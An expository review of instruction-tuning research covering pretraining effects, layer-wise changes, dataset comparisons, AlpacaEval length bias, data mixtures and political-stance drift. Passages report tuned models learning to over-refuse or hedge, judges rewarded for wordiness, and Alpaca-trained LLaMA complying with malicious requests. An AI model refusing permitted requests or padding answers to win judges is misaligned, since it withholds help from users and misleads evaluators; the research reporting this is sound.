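All these results depend on what the base model saw in pretraining. If that text included thousands of conversations with an assistant, response tuning would be bringing back behaviour the model had already learned from instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining. Its results were close to Llama-2-7B's, so deliberately added instruction data is not the whole explanation. In most of their experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Olmo 3 from the end of its first pretraining stage, before the point at which its developers describe adding instruction data.

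Neither choice removes every example of a question followed by an answer. An and colleagues suggest that models may learn the pattern from forums such as Stack Exchange, which pretraining collections often include.

Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, measured how much deliberately adding instruction data can change a base model. They gave four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters an extra stage of pretraining that mixed ordinary text with examples from a set of about 130 million instruction–response pairs. They varied the share of instruction data from 0% to 100% but kept the number of training steps the same.

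Without any later tuning, the models that had received only ordinary text in this stage scored very low on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following. Scores improved most between 0% and 20% instruction data, and little above 80%. More instruction data in this stage also led to better scores after the models went through the same fine-tuning on about a million examples. If a study adds 1,000 examples to a model already trained on instruction data in this stage, counting only those examples would greatly underestimate how much instruction data the finished assistant needed.

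Kodama and Oda note that two of their starting models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, may already have seen instruction data, since the developers haven't fully disclosed what was in pretraining. They did not try response tuning. Running it on the models with 0% and 20% instruction data would show how much its success depends on instruction data the model has already seen.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Introducing talkie*. They pretrained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no chatbots or web forums. Ordinary instruction datasets would have given it modern knowledge and ways of responding, so they took instruction–response pairs from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias.

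Tuning on these pairs seems to have produced a rather poor assistant. At the start of the next stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the model's instruction following at 2.0 out of 5. Levine and colleagues then used Claude's judgements for preference optimisation, which raised the rating to 3.4, and later trained the model on conversations with another Claude model. The modern judge also affected the model's style. After preference optimisation, a smaller version wrote in "listicles", the numbered articles common on the web.

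The low rating fits the idea that modern pretraining text makes instruction tuning easier, but there are other explanations. The old manuals may have been poor training data for the requests in the test, and scanning errors had damaged much of the pretraining text. The model had also not been fully isolated from modern text, since it knew some details about the United Nations.

Levine and colleagues also trained a twin with the same design on modern web text. Tuning both models on the same examples, with and without the instructions, would be a much better test of the effect of pretraining. They do not report this experiment, but other researchers could run it, since talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers the modern twin for controlled comparisons.

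### Where in the model the change occurs

A language model processes text in successive steps called layers. If tuning mainly changes style, one might expect it to alter only the last layers, just before the model chooses a word. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral layer by layer. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the two versions' internal activity was nearly identical until about layer 56, then diverged in the last few layers. In a smaller OLMo 2 model, fine-tuning changed the weights of the last layer about twice as much as those of the early layers.

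But the layers that change most aren't necessarily the best ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues tuned OLMo 2 7B for school mathematics, the model scored 37.5% when they trained a block of intermediate layers and 28% when they spread a similar number of trainable weights over all the layers. Training only the last fifth of a smaller model did worse than training all of it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got poor results on mathematics when they trained only Olmo 3's final output step. A change that shows up near the output may therefore depend on adjustments in earlier layers.

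Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned models, which would be a more direct way to find which layers produce the new behaviour. The swaps changed scores on MMLU's exam questions by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, too little to identify those layers.

Measures of overall similarity can also miss changes in particular features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity stayed at least 96% similar after fine-tuning. When a separate tool split this activity into thousands of narrower features, the similarity was as low as 56% in one late layer. This is weak evidence about how a base model becomes an assistant, because Chopra started with a version of Gemma 3 that was already instruction-tuned.

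### What "reveals rather than teaches" can mean

Researchers often say that instruction tuning reveals abilities instead of teaching them. For everyday requests, this fairly describes a model's ability to match a relevant answer to a question. Response tuning gives a model no examples of questions paired with answers, and the three rules involve no training, yet both produce models that answer. A brief round of tuning mostly adds a tendency to answer, in a particular style.

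"Instruction following without instruction data" describes only the tuning stage. A base model may have already learnt to answer during pretraining, from forums or from millions of instruction examples. A tuned model can still do new things. Training on instruction-response pairs made models better at following exact requirements, and post-training raised the best mathematics scores that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach with any program.

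A short program also does not prove that the model already had an ability. Task complexity measures the length of the program but not how long it runs. A few kilobytes of code could have a model invent arithmetic problems, attempt them, check the results and train on its successes for weeks. The model might gain new skills this way.

A small change can also matter a great deal to users. In URIAL, a prompt of about a thousand tokens turned a base model with very low safety ratings into one that usually handled harmful requests well. Someone could just as easily write a prompt of that length asking for the opposite, so the small amount of information needed to set a default has no bearing on whether the default is good.

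## Twelve datasets compared on one base model

OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with models trained on academic tasks varied the training method as well as the data. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test by training a separate copy of the same base model, LLaMA 13B, on each of twelve public datasets. They put every dataset into the same chat format, made two training passes over each, and gave all the resulting models the same tests.

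### The datasets and the scores

Three of the datasets are academic: Super-NaturalInstructions, 100,000 examples sampled from FLAN V2, and a separate set of 100,000 chain-of-thought examples from FLAN V2. People wrote two others from scratch. Employees of Databricks, a data company, wrote the 15,011 single exchanges in Dolly. Volunteers wrote the sample conversations in Open Assistant, which cover many languages and supplied 34,795 examples. The remaining seven datasets, including Alpaca and a public copy of the ShareGPT conversations, contain answers written by language models, mostly OpenAI's.

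The win rates below come from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

| Training data | Mean training answer (tokens) | MMLU exams | School mathematics | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 13B) | – | 42.3% | 14.5% | – |
| FLAN V2 | 31.2 | 50.6% | 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 38.7 | 49.7% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
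| Chain of thought | 53.2 | 44.2% | 40.0% | 6.0% |
| Alpaca | 64.6 | 45.0% | 9.5% | 21.9% |
| Dolly | 91.3 | 45.6% | 18.0% | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant | 212.5 | 43.3% | 15.0% | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 49.3% | 27.0% | 70.5% |

FLAN V2 gave the best MMLU score of all twelve datasets and the lowest win rate. The model trained on Open Assistant gained only one point on MMLU but won more than half of its comparisons. ShareGPT gave the highest win rate and an MMLU score close to FLAN V2's, so a single dataset can make a model good at both exams and conversation. Across the twelve datasets, the correlation between MMLU score and win rate is about 0.2. It is close to zero without Self-Instruct, which did badly on both.

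When the prompt included five sample questions, the base model's MMLU score rose to 46.4%. The ShareGPT model was then only 1.3 points ahead of it, while the FLAN V2 model was 4.8 points ahead. Much of ShareGPT's exam gain therefore seems limited to prompts without sample questions. The mathematics gain depended on model size. LLaMA 7B scored 10.0% before training on ShareGPT and 9.5% afterwards.

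Academic and conversational data did move some other scores in opposite directions. On programming problems, FLAN V2 lowered the base model's score from 28.6% to 16.8%, while ShareGPT raised it to 34.1%. On TyDiQA, the test with questions in 11 languages, FLAN V2 raised the score from 43.2 to 47.2 and ShareGPT lowered it to 30.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that models lost some of their ability in other languages because most of the datasets are almost entirely in English. But Open Assistant is multilingual and still lowered the score to 33.4, which counts against this explanation. The test's word-overlap scoring, which penalises longer answers, is a likelier cause.

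### Why some mathematics scores fell

For the mathematics test, Wang and colleagues put eight problems with worked solutions in the prompt, followed by a new problem. They used 200 problems, so a score near 14.5% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Several of the smaller changes in the table could be chance, but the fall from 29 correct answers to 8 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions is too large to be explained that way.

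The Super-NaturalInstructions model may have scored only 4.0% because training on labels and phrases taught it to skip the working. The scoring program took the last number in the response, so it would have counted a correct bare number, but LLaMA 13B seldom gets such a problem right without working. The base model scored 7.0% in another version of the test, where the examples in the prompt showed only final answers. A model that had learned to skip the working should score about the same even when the prompt shows full solutions, and 4.0% is not reliably different from 7.0% on 200 problems.

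The average length of the training answers doesn't explain the result by itself. FLAN V2 raised the score to 20.0% with shorter answers than those in Super-NaturalInstructions, while Alpaca lowered it with longer ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to datasets with little or no written-out reasoning, and FLAN V2 contains a small amount of it. The dataset containing only chain-of-thought examples raised the score to 40.0%, though its answers average only 53 tokens. When the prompt showed answers without reasoning, the FLAN V2 model scored 3.0% and the chain-of-thought model 12.5%, so most of their success depended on writing out the steps.

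A second reasoning test partly supports this account. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, LLaMA 7B trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 37.4% when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, compared with 32.2% for the base model. When the examples included reasoning, the trained model scored 3.3% and the base model 33.0%. The 7B model could evidently still do the tasks, but it could no longer use a prompt that called for reasoning. The 13B model did badly with both kinds of prompt, so it may have lost more than the tendency to write out its reasoning.

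### GPT-4's preference for long answers

The win rates in the table closely track the length of the training answers. To see how closely GPT-4's choices followed length, Wang and colleagues counted the unique tokens in each model's responses, a number that rises with longer answers and more varied wording. Across the 13B models, the average count had a correlation of 0.96 with the win rate.

They also built a dummy judge that always chose the answer with more unique tokens. Its win rates were higher than GPT-4's, but a linear fit to them explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's. Counting unique tokens could therefore have ranked the models in much the same order.

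GPT-4 may have been judging more than length. A label or a phrase is a poor reply to someone who wants advice, so the academic models probably deserved to lose most of their comparisons. Longer training answers may also come from better sources. But if helpful answers and long answers nearly always come from the same models, we can't tell from the win rates whether GPT-4 was rewarding helpfulness or length.

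The choice of instructions adds a smaller bias. AlpacaEval takes 188 of its 805 instructions from Open Assistant's test set, so a model trained on Open Assistant is tested partly on requests from the same source as its training data.

### The length-controlled win rate

Once developers began competing on AlpacaEval's public leaderboard, some could gain places by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as those of the baseline, the fixed opponent. By then the baseline was GPT-4 Turbo. For each model, they fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

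P(win on x) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ_x)

Here x is an instruction, and θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The difference in length between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so making a long answer even longer has little further effect. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this model. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_x, and how strongly that difficulty affects this model, ψ. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns the total z into a probability. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and average the probabilities over all 805 instructions.

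Suppose, for example, that θ is −1, φ is 0.8, the last term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the total is −1 + 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ −0.39, which gives a 40% chance of winning. With d at zero, the total is −1 and the chance is 27%, so the other 13 percentage points came from length.

The correction makes AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate by changing the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when Dubois and colleagues asked it for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise. With length control, these figures became 51.6% and 41.9%. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although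 an increase of this size could be due to chance.

Models that gave short answers gained most from the correction for length. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Alpaca 7B's win rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.9%, but it was still far behind GPT-4 Turbo.

Length control can't settle the 2023 comparison. It needs the verdict and both answer lengths for every instruction, so the published averages aren't enough to correct the old win rates. It would also be least reliable for the academic models. If nearly all of a model's answers are far shorter than the baseline's, the length term hardly varies, and the formula has little basis for telling the effect of short answers from the effect of unhelpful ones. Dubois and colleagues also added a mild penalty on the length coefficient, so that developers couldn't raise a score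 by cutting off bad answers. When the two effects are hard to separate, this penalty makes the formula attribute a low win rate to the model's quality before attributing it to short answers.

Length-controlled win rates can still be manipulated to some extent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. Controlling for length also leaves other biases in place, such as a preference for lists.

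### Conversation, length or something else

Among the twelve datasets, multi-turn chats were neither necessary nor sufficient for a high win rate. Baize consists of chats that ChatGPT held with itself, with about three exchanges in each, but its answers average only 53 tokens. The model trained on it won 21.9% of comparisons, the same as the model trained on Alpaca, whose examples are single exchanges. GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions are also single exchanges, but they are much longer, and the model trained on them won 63.1%.

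Human authorship doesn't explain the results either. People wrote both Dolly and Open Assistant, and training on Open Assistant produced a win rate more than four times as high. Open Assistant's answers are more than twice as long, but its requests and writers also differ from Dolly's.

ShareGPT differs from the academic data in almost every respect. Its users asked for help with programming, résumés, pronunciation and fan fiction, and ChatGPT wrote most of the replies. It also contains far more text. Multiplying the number of examples by the average answer length gives at least 60 million tokens for ShareGPT and about 3 million for the FLAN V2 sample. Datasets can differ in length even when they have the same number of examples. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), such datasets differed by a factor of about 20 in answer tokens. The choice of dataset accounted for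 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while batch size and learning rate accounted for almost none. Loss doesn't measure how well a model answers, but the result shows how much datasets can differ.

Wang and colleagues' experiment was a good guide to which public dataset to use in 2023, but it is weaker evidence that a conversational style by itself makes a model a better assistant or worse at exams.

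### Toxic and evasive answers

Wang and colleagues tested the models' safety with ToxiGen, a collection of prompts designed to draw out hateful text about 14 groups of people. A separate classifier judged whether each continuation was toxic.

| LLaMA 13B trained on | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.6% |
| Code-Alpaca | 92.0% |
| Dolly | 78.9% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 77.3% |
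| FLAN V2 | 61.4% |
| Alpaca | 58.1% |
| Open Assistant | 5.2% |
| ShareGPT | 2.5% |

The comparison with the untuned model is rough, because it received the bare text while the others received a request to complete it. The differences among the tuned models are more informative, and they show that learning to follow instructions doesn't reliably make a model less toxic. Gudibande and colleagues' experiment didn't settle whether all assistant training reduces toxicity, and the results for Dolly and Code-Alpaca suggest that it doesn't. Reducing toxicity doesn't require answers from ChatGPT either, since the volunteers' conversations in Open Assistant worked almost as well at this size, though much less well on the 7B model.

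ChatGPT itself produced toxic text for 27.7% of the prompts, more than ten times the ShareGPT model's rate. Wang and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had learnt to refuse anything moderately offensive, whereas ChatGPT balanced refusing with being helpful.

Something similar may have happened on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A 13B model trained on ShareGPT answered 68.5% of the questions truthfully, and a 30B model answered 81.4% truthfully. But the share of answers containing useful information fell from 91.2% to 71.0%, possibly because the larger model avoided more falsehoods by hedging or declining to answer.

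### Tülu and the human raters

Since no dataset was best at everything, Wang and colleagues combined seven of them: FLAN V2, the chain-of-thought set, Dolly, Open Assistant, ShareGPT, Code-Alpaca and GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions. They called the resulting models *Tülu*.

| LLaMA 13B trained on | MMLU exams | Mathematics | TyDiQA | Programming | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
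| The four human-written or academic sets | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| All seven sets (Tülu) | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Tülu had the best average across the tests, although other models beat it on most of them. Compared with training on ShareGPT alone, Tülu's mixture raised the mathematics score by 13.5 points and lowered the win rate by 14. Adding academic data to conversations can therefore lower a model's win rate, at least with a judge biased towards long answers.

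A small safe dataset can also lose its effect in a large mixture. The 13B model trained on the first four sets wrote toxic text for 76.9% of the ToxiGen prompts. That mixture included all of Open Assistant, which had reduced the rate to 5.2% when used alone but made up only 14% of the examples here. Adding ShareGPT and the other two sets reduced the rate to 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues recruited 18 researchers and students to compare models on 332 instructions. For each pair of answers, the raters marked each one as acceptable or not, then chose the more helpful. They favoured the 65B Tülu model over the 7B one, and ChatGPT over both, as GPT-4 had.

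GPT-4 gave the 7B Tülu model a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65B model trained only on the four human-written or academic sets (43.4%), but human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. A judge that only picks the better of two answers gives no credit to one that is correct and sufficient but less detailed. The raters didn't evaluate the models trained on single datasets, so the evidence for the gap between FLAN V2 and ShareGPT comes only from GPT-4's judgements.

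### Later comparisons

In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) compared conversation with question answering on much smaller models. They trained models with 100 million and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words, roughly as much language as a ten-year-old has encountered. They then tuned the models on transcripts of spoken conversations, on questions and answers generated by Llama 3.2 3B from Simple English Wikipedia, or on both.

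Instruction tuning produced small, inconsistent gains. After further training on standard classification tasks, models tuned on both sets did somewhat better than the untuned ones, most consistently when they were tuned on one set after the other. Models tuned on a single set did no better than the untuned ones, and those tuned on the conversational set came last. In tests without further training, the model tuned only on the Wikipedia questions ranked highest, but instruction tuning had no clear overall benefit.

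Neither dataset closely resembles the data that developers use for assistants. The conversations were between ordinary speakers, and there were two and a half times as many question-and-answer examples. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that no test required a model to hold a conversation. The study suggests that very small models gain little from either kind of data, but it doesn't show which kind would make a better assistant.

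A much larger experiment gave every dataset the same number of examples, which removed one weakness of the 2023 comparison. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape ...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from twelve base models, most of them on 1,000 examples from a single dataset. Training on Alpaca or on UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations, improved scores on most tests. FLAN lowered most scores, except on Natural Questions, which was part of the FLAN data. The curated LIMA examples did less well than Alpaca.

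The poor result for FLAN doesn't necessarily contradict its strong MMLU score in 2023, because the two teams used different data. Harada and colleagues took their examples from a few of the original FLAN tasks, such as yes-or-no questions and reading comprehension. The 2023 team used FLAN V2, which covers far more tasks and includes some written-out reasoning. Harada and colleagues also used newer base models, which had less to learn about answering exam questions.

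Harada and colleagues found that a dataset's perplexity predicted its benefit better than its text length or its similarity to the test. Datasets to which the base model already assigned high probability tended to help more. This fits the view that brief tuning works best when it draws on what a model can already do. The pattern may also reflect differences between types of dataset, since many words in a fluent paragraph are easier for a base model to predict than a bare label.

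Biased judges explain only part of the advantage of long answers. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used the same settings to train models on more than 120 datasets and tested them mostly on questions with definite answers. The average length of a dataset's responses had a correlation of 0.81 with the trained model's score in mathematics, but −0.29 in programming. The value of length depends on what the extra text contains. Long mathematical answers usually include reasoning steps, but a longer program isn't necessarily a better one.

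The same project shows that a ranking of datasets can quickly go out of date. When the team moved from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the order of the mathematics datasets hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For general instruction datasets, the correlation was −0.32, so those that had helped the older model most tended to help the newer one less. The team suggests that Qwen3 had already learnt what general instruction datasets teach. The order in which twelve datasets improved LLaMA in 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to how they would rank on a current base model.

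### How later open models mix their data

Developers of open models still use the approach behind Tülu and combine academic tasks, real chats and material for particular skills. The table shows how much of three such mixtures comes from the older types of data. The two later mixtures use WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and OpenAI's models, instead of ShareGPT.

| | Tülu (2023) | Tülu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
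|---|---|---|---|
| Total examples | About 491,000 | 939,344 | 2,152,112 |
| Chats with real users | 168,864 (34%) | 100,000 (11%) | 302,406 (14%) |
| FLAN | 100,000 (20%) | 89,982 (10%) | 89,981 (4%) |
| Open Assistant | 34,795 (7%) | 7,132 (0.8%) | 7,132 (0.3%) |

Most of the growth has come from mathematics, programming, puzzles, exact instructions, safety and software tool use. Neither of the later mixtures includes the original Alpaca data or Dolly. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that its developers dropped ShareGPT for legal reasons, because users who shared their chats had not agreed to their use in training. They also removed responses with information about models or their developers, which should help prevent a model from introducing itself as ChatGPT.

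The Tülu 3 team removed one part of the training data at a time and retrained the 8B model to measure what each part contributed. Without WildChat, the length-controlled win rate fell from 12.4% to 7.5%, while the MMLU score fell by only 1.1 points. Real chats therefore help with open-ended requests, even after correcting for length. The other parts had similarly specific effects. Without the mathematics data, the score on school mathematics fell from 76.2% to 64.1%. Without the safety data, the safety score fell from 93.1% to 74.7%, and most other scores barely changed.

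Ettinger and colleagues ran the reverse experiment for Olmo 3, adding one type of data at a time to a mixture of 100,000 examples. This nearly repeats the comparison of FLAN with conversational data, but on a newer base model, OLMo 2.

| Training data | MMLU exams | BIG-Bench Hard | School mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 50.0 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 5.8 |
| With FLAN added | 51.9 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 5.8 |
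| With WildChat added | 51.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 19.2 |

FLAN and WildChat raised the MMLU score by the same amount. FLAN helped more with reasoning, and only WildChat improved the model's answers to open-ended requests. Neither dataset lowered any of the four scores, so a developer with room for both has good reason to include them.

Developers have kept using old requests after replacing the answers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, so a conversation that began with an older model may now train a model to write like GPT-4.1. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model with a different architecture, reports using the Olmo 3 Instruct data unchanged.

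Preference optimisation strongly affects how much these newer models write. Preferred responses in the training data are often much longer than rejected ones, so training on them also teaches a model to be wordy. Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept only chat examples whose two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The less wordy model scored lower on some mathematics tests, but the developers almost always preferred it when they tried it. After the final stage of reinforcement learning, it also outscored the wordier version on most benchmarks.

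## Political stances and refusals after training on Alpaca or WildChat

A model asked whether a country should stop immigration can say yes, say no, set out both sides or decline to answer, and that choice is part of its default behaviour. Neither Alpaca nor WildChat was compiled to teach political views, but training on either changes how often a model takes a side. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues measured the change by training the same base models on each dataset and testing them at intervals.

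### The WildChat conversations

WildChat, which replaced ShareGPT in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 mixtures, contains about a million conversations. To collect them, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) put two free chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, and required users to agree to share their chats. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replies in 76% of the conversations. Replies average 441 tokens, compared with 65 in Alpaca.

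OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 0.01% of Alpaca's instructions, so the chatbots in WildChat had far more occasion to refuse. They did not always refuse, and the tool also flagged 5.18% of their replies. Later WildChat data need more care because the 4.8-million-conversation release has huge, irregular spikes in traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the activity that isn't real conversation.

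### From answers to stances

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. Each training run made three passes over about 47,000 Alpaca examples or 256,000 English WildChat examples.

Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, climate change and the death penalty. The researchers took the questions from PRISM, a set of prompts written by people in 75 countries, and removed purely factual ones. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

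The labels describe an answer's stance on the topic, however the question is worded. A "no" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as support, because it favours immigration. Balanced answers and refusals both count as neutral.

*Drift magnitude* is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. If the average probability of support rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is 0.15. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

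### The immigration questions

Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training took about 6,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 500, so the change was nearly complete by about the first checkpoint. It may have happened even faster, because there was no earlier checkpoint to measure.

Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but raised the support share by 0.15. Since the three shares add up to 1, opposition must have fallen by about 0.16. On the other topics too, WildChat made models more neutral, while Alpaca made them more supportive.

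The base model's stance before training is the least certain of these measurements, because a base model may not answer the question at all and GPT-4o still has to assign a stance to its text. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), a later study, does not score base models.

### GPT-3.5's caution and other explanations

To see what the models had learnt from, Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples similar to their test questions and had GPT-4o classify them. It labelled 72.3% of the WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supporting the topic. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Refusals therefore make up roughly 45% of all the WildChat examples on these topics (0.723 × 0.62 ≈ 0.45).

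The paper attributes WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral or refusing replies. For Alpaca, it cites earlier findings that machine-written data are often too agreeable. The choice of topics may also have contributed. Few people would write against "work-life balance and fair labor rights", for example, and a list of tips for leaving the office on time could count as support without being political.

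The datasets differ in more than their teacher. WildChat also has longer replies, conversations that often run to several turns, more provocative requests and over five times as many training examples. Even with the same cautious teacher, tame requests would have produced few refusals. Length may also have affected the scores, because the researchers cut off every test answer at 256 tokens, and a long answer that set out both sides before reaching a conclusion could have looked neutral. The experiment shows that the choice of dataset changes a model's stances, but it can't separate the effect of GPT-3.5 from that of the conversational format.

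A fairer test would keep WildChat's prompts and change the teacher. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, already collected the data by having more than 50 open models reply to the same prompts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the replies of two of these models and counted formatting marks in 80 test answers. The Qwen teacher used bold type 741 times and its student 808 times, while the Llama teacher used it 406 times and its student 331 times. Feuer and Hegde did not measure political stances. Putting the 550 questions to students of different teachers would show whether they adopt a teacher's stances as readily as its use of bold type.

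### Preference optimisation with weak and strong contrasts

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation to their tuned models, using two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three algorithms. PPO uses a reward model and reinforcement learning, as InstructGPT's training did, while DPO and SimPO learn directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The table shows how much the support share changed with UltraFeedback.

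| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The researchers describe the drift as minimal or absent. That description fits abortion but understates the drift on climate change, where SimPO produced a shift of 0.27, more than the 0.15 by which Alpaca had raised support for immigration. All three algorithms also made the model somewhat less neutral on all three topics. All of these changes are smaller than the 0.38 shift from training on WildChat.

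Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ mainly in length, tone and wording. The loss for DPO shows why this matters:

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(c) / p₀(c)) − log(p(r) / p₀(r))])

Here c is the chosen answer and r is the rejected one. p is the probability the model currently gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave that answer at the start of this stage. β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. If both answers are neutral and an update doubles the probability of each, both logarithms rise by log 2, the increases cancel, and the loss stays the same. Training can lower the loss only through differences between the two answers, so pairs whose answers take the same stance do little to change a model's stance.

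To test this, the researchers built a dataset of strongly contrasting answers. For each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer in favour of the topic and one against. One version of the dataset marked the supportive answer as chosen, and the other marked the opposing answer. The next table shows the change in the preferred stance for Llama 3 3B after training on WildChat.

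| Algorithm | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO removed much of the neutrality the model had learnt from WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favours, but moves the model only part of the way towards a stance it doesn't favour. The immigration figures fit that conclusion, but the abortion figures don't, since opposition rose by 0.90. They attribute SimPO's smaller effect to its training signal, which fades once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

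PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, which the researchers give as the reason it changed so little. However, their appendix reports that PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 in a Llama model trained on Alpaca. That figure needs checking, because the appendix gives exactly the same drift magnitudes for a Qwen model, and at least one set is probably a mistake.

### Leanings from pretraining

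The *Value Drifts* experiments don't show how much of a model's politics comes from pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied this with OLMo 3, whose developers have published the data for every training stage. They used language models to classify samples of the data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Political documents were rarer in the instruction data than in the pretraining data, but they skewed further left. The instruction data had 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in the main pretraining collection.

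On eight policy issues, the base model leaned the same way as the tuned versions, though less strongly. The base model's stances had a correlation of 0.92 with the stances in the main pretraining data, and the instruction-tuned model's stances had a correlation of 0.96 with those in the instruction data.

These correlations are limited evidence because they are based on only eight issues. The pretraining collections of different developers also agree with one another almost as closely (0.96 on average), so a model would match nearly any of them. Better evidence comes from the base model, which already had the same leanings, so instruction tuning can't have created them.

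Ceron and colleagues score only the questions a model answers, whereas Bhatia and colleagues count a refusal as neutral. Both studies' results could be true if pretraining mostly determines which way a model leans and instruction data mostly determine how often it takes a side. WildChat's effect fits this idea well, but Alpaca's doesn't, because training on Alpaca moved answers on immigration from opposition to support and left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged.

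Instruction data can also weaken an attitude that a model acquired earlier. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already learnt compassion for animals from synthetic text and trained it further on either general helpfulness data, including Dolly, or programming data. On English questions about the treatment of animals, the model trained on programming data scored 32 percentage points higher than the one trained on helpfulness data, which had lost much more of the effect of the earlier training.

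### Safety examples added to Alpaca

A model's stated opinion does not reliably predict what it will write on request. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that LLaMA 7B trained on Alpaca usually disagreed with a hateful claim when the prompt began "Do you think that", but often complied when told to write an argument for the same claim. The model also gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 24 for a model trained on Open Assistant conversations. This difference is in line with the Open Assistant dataset's much lower toxicity score in the twelve-dataset comparison.

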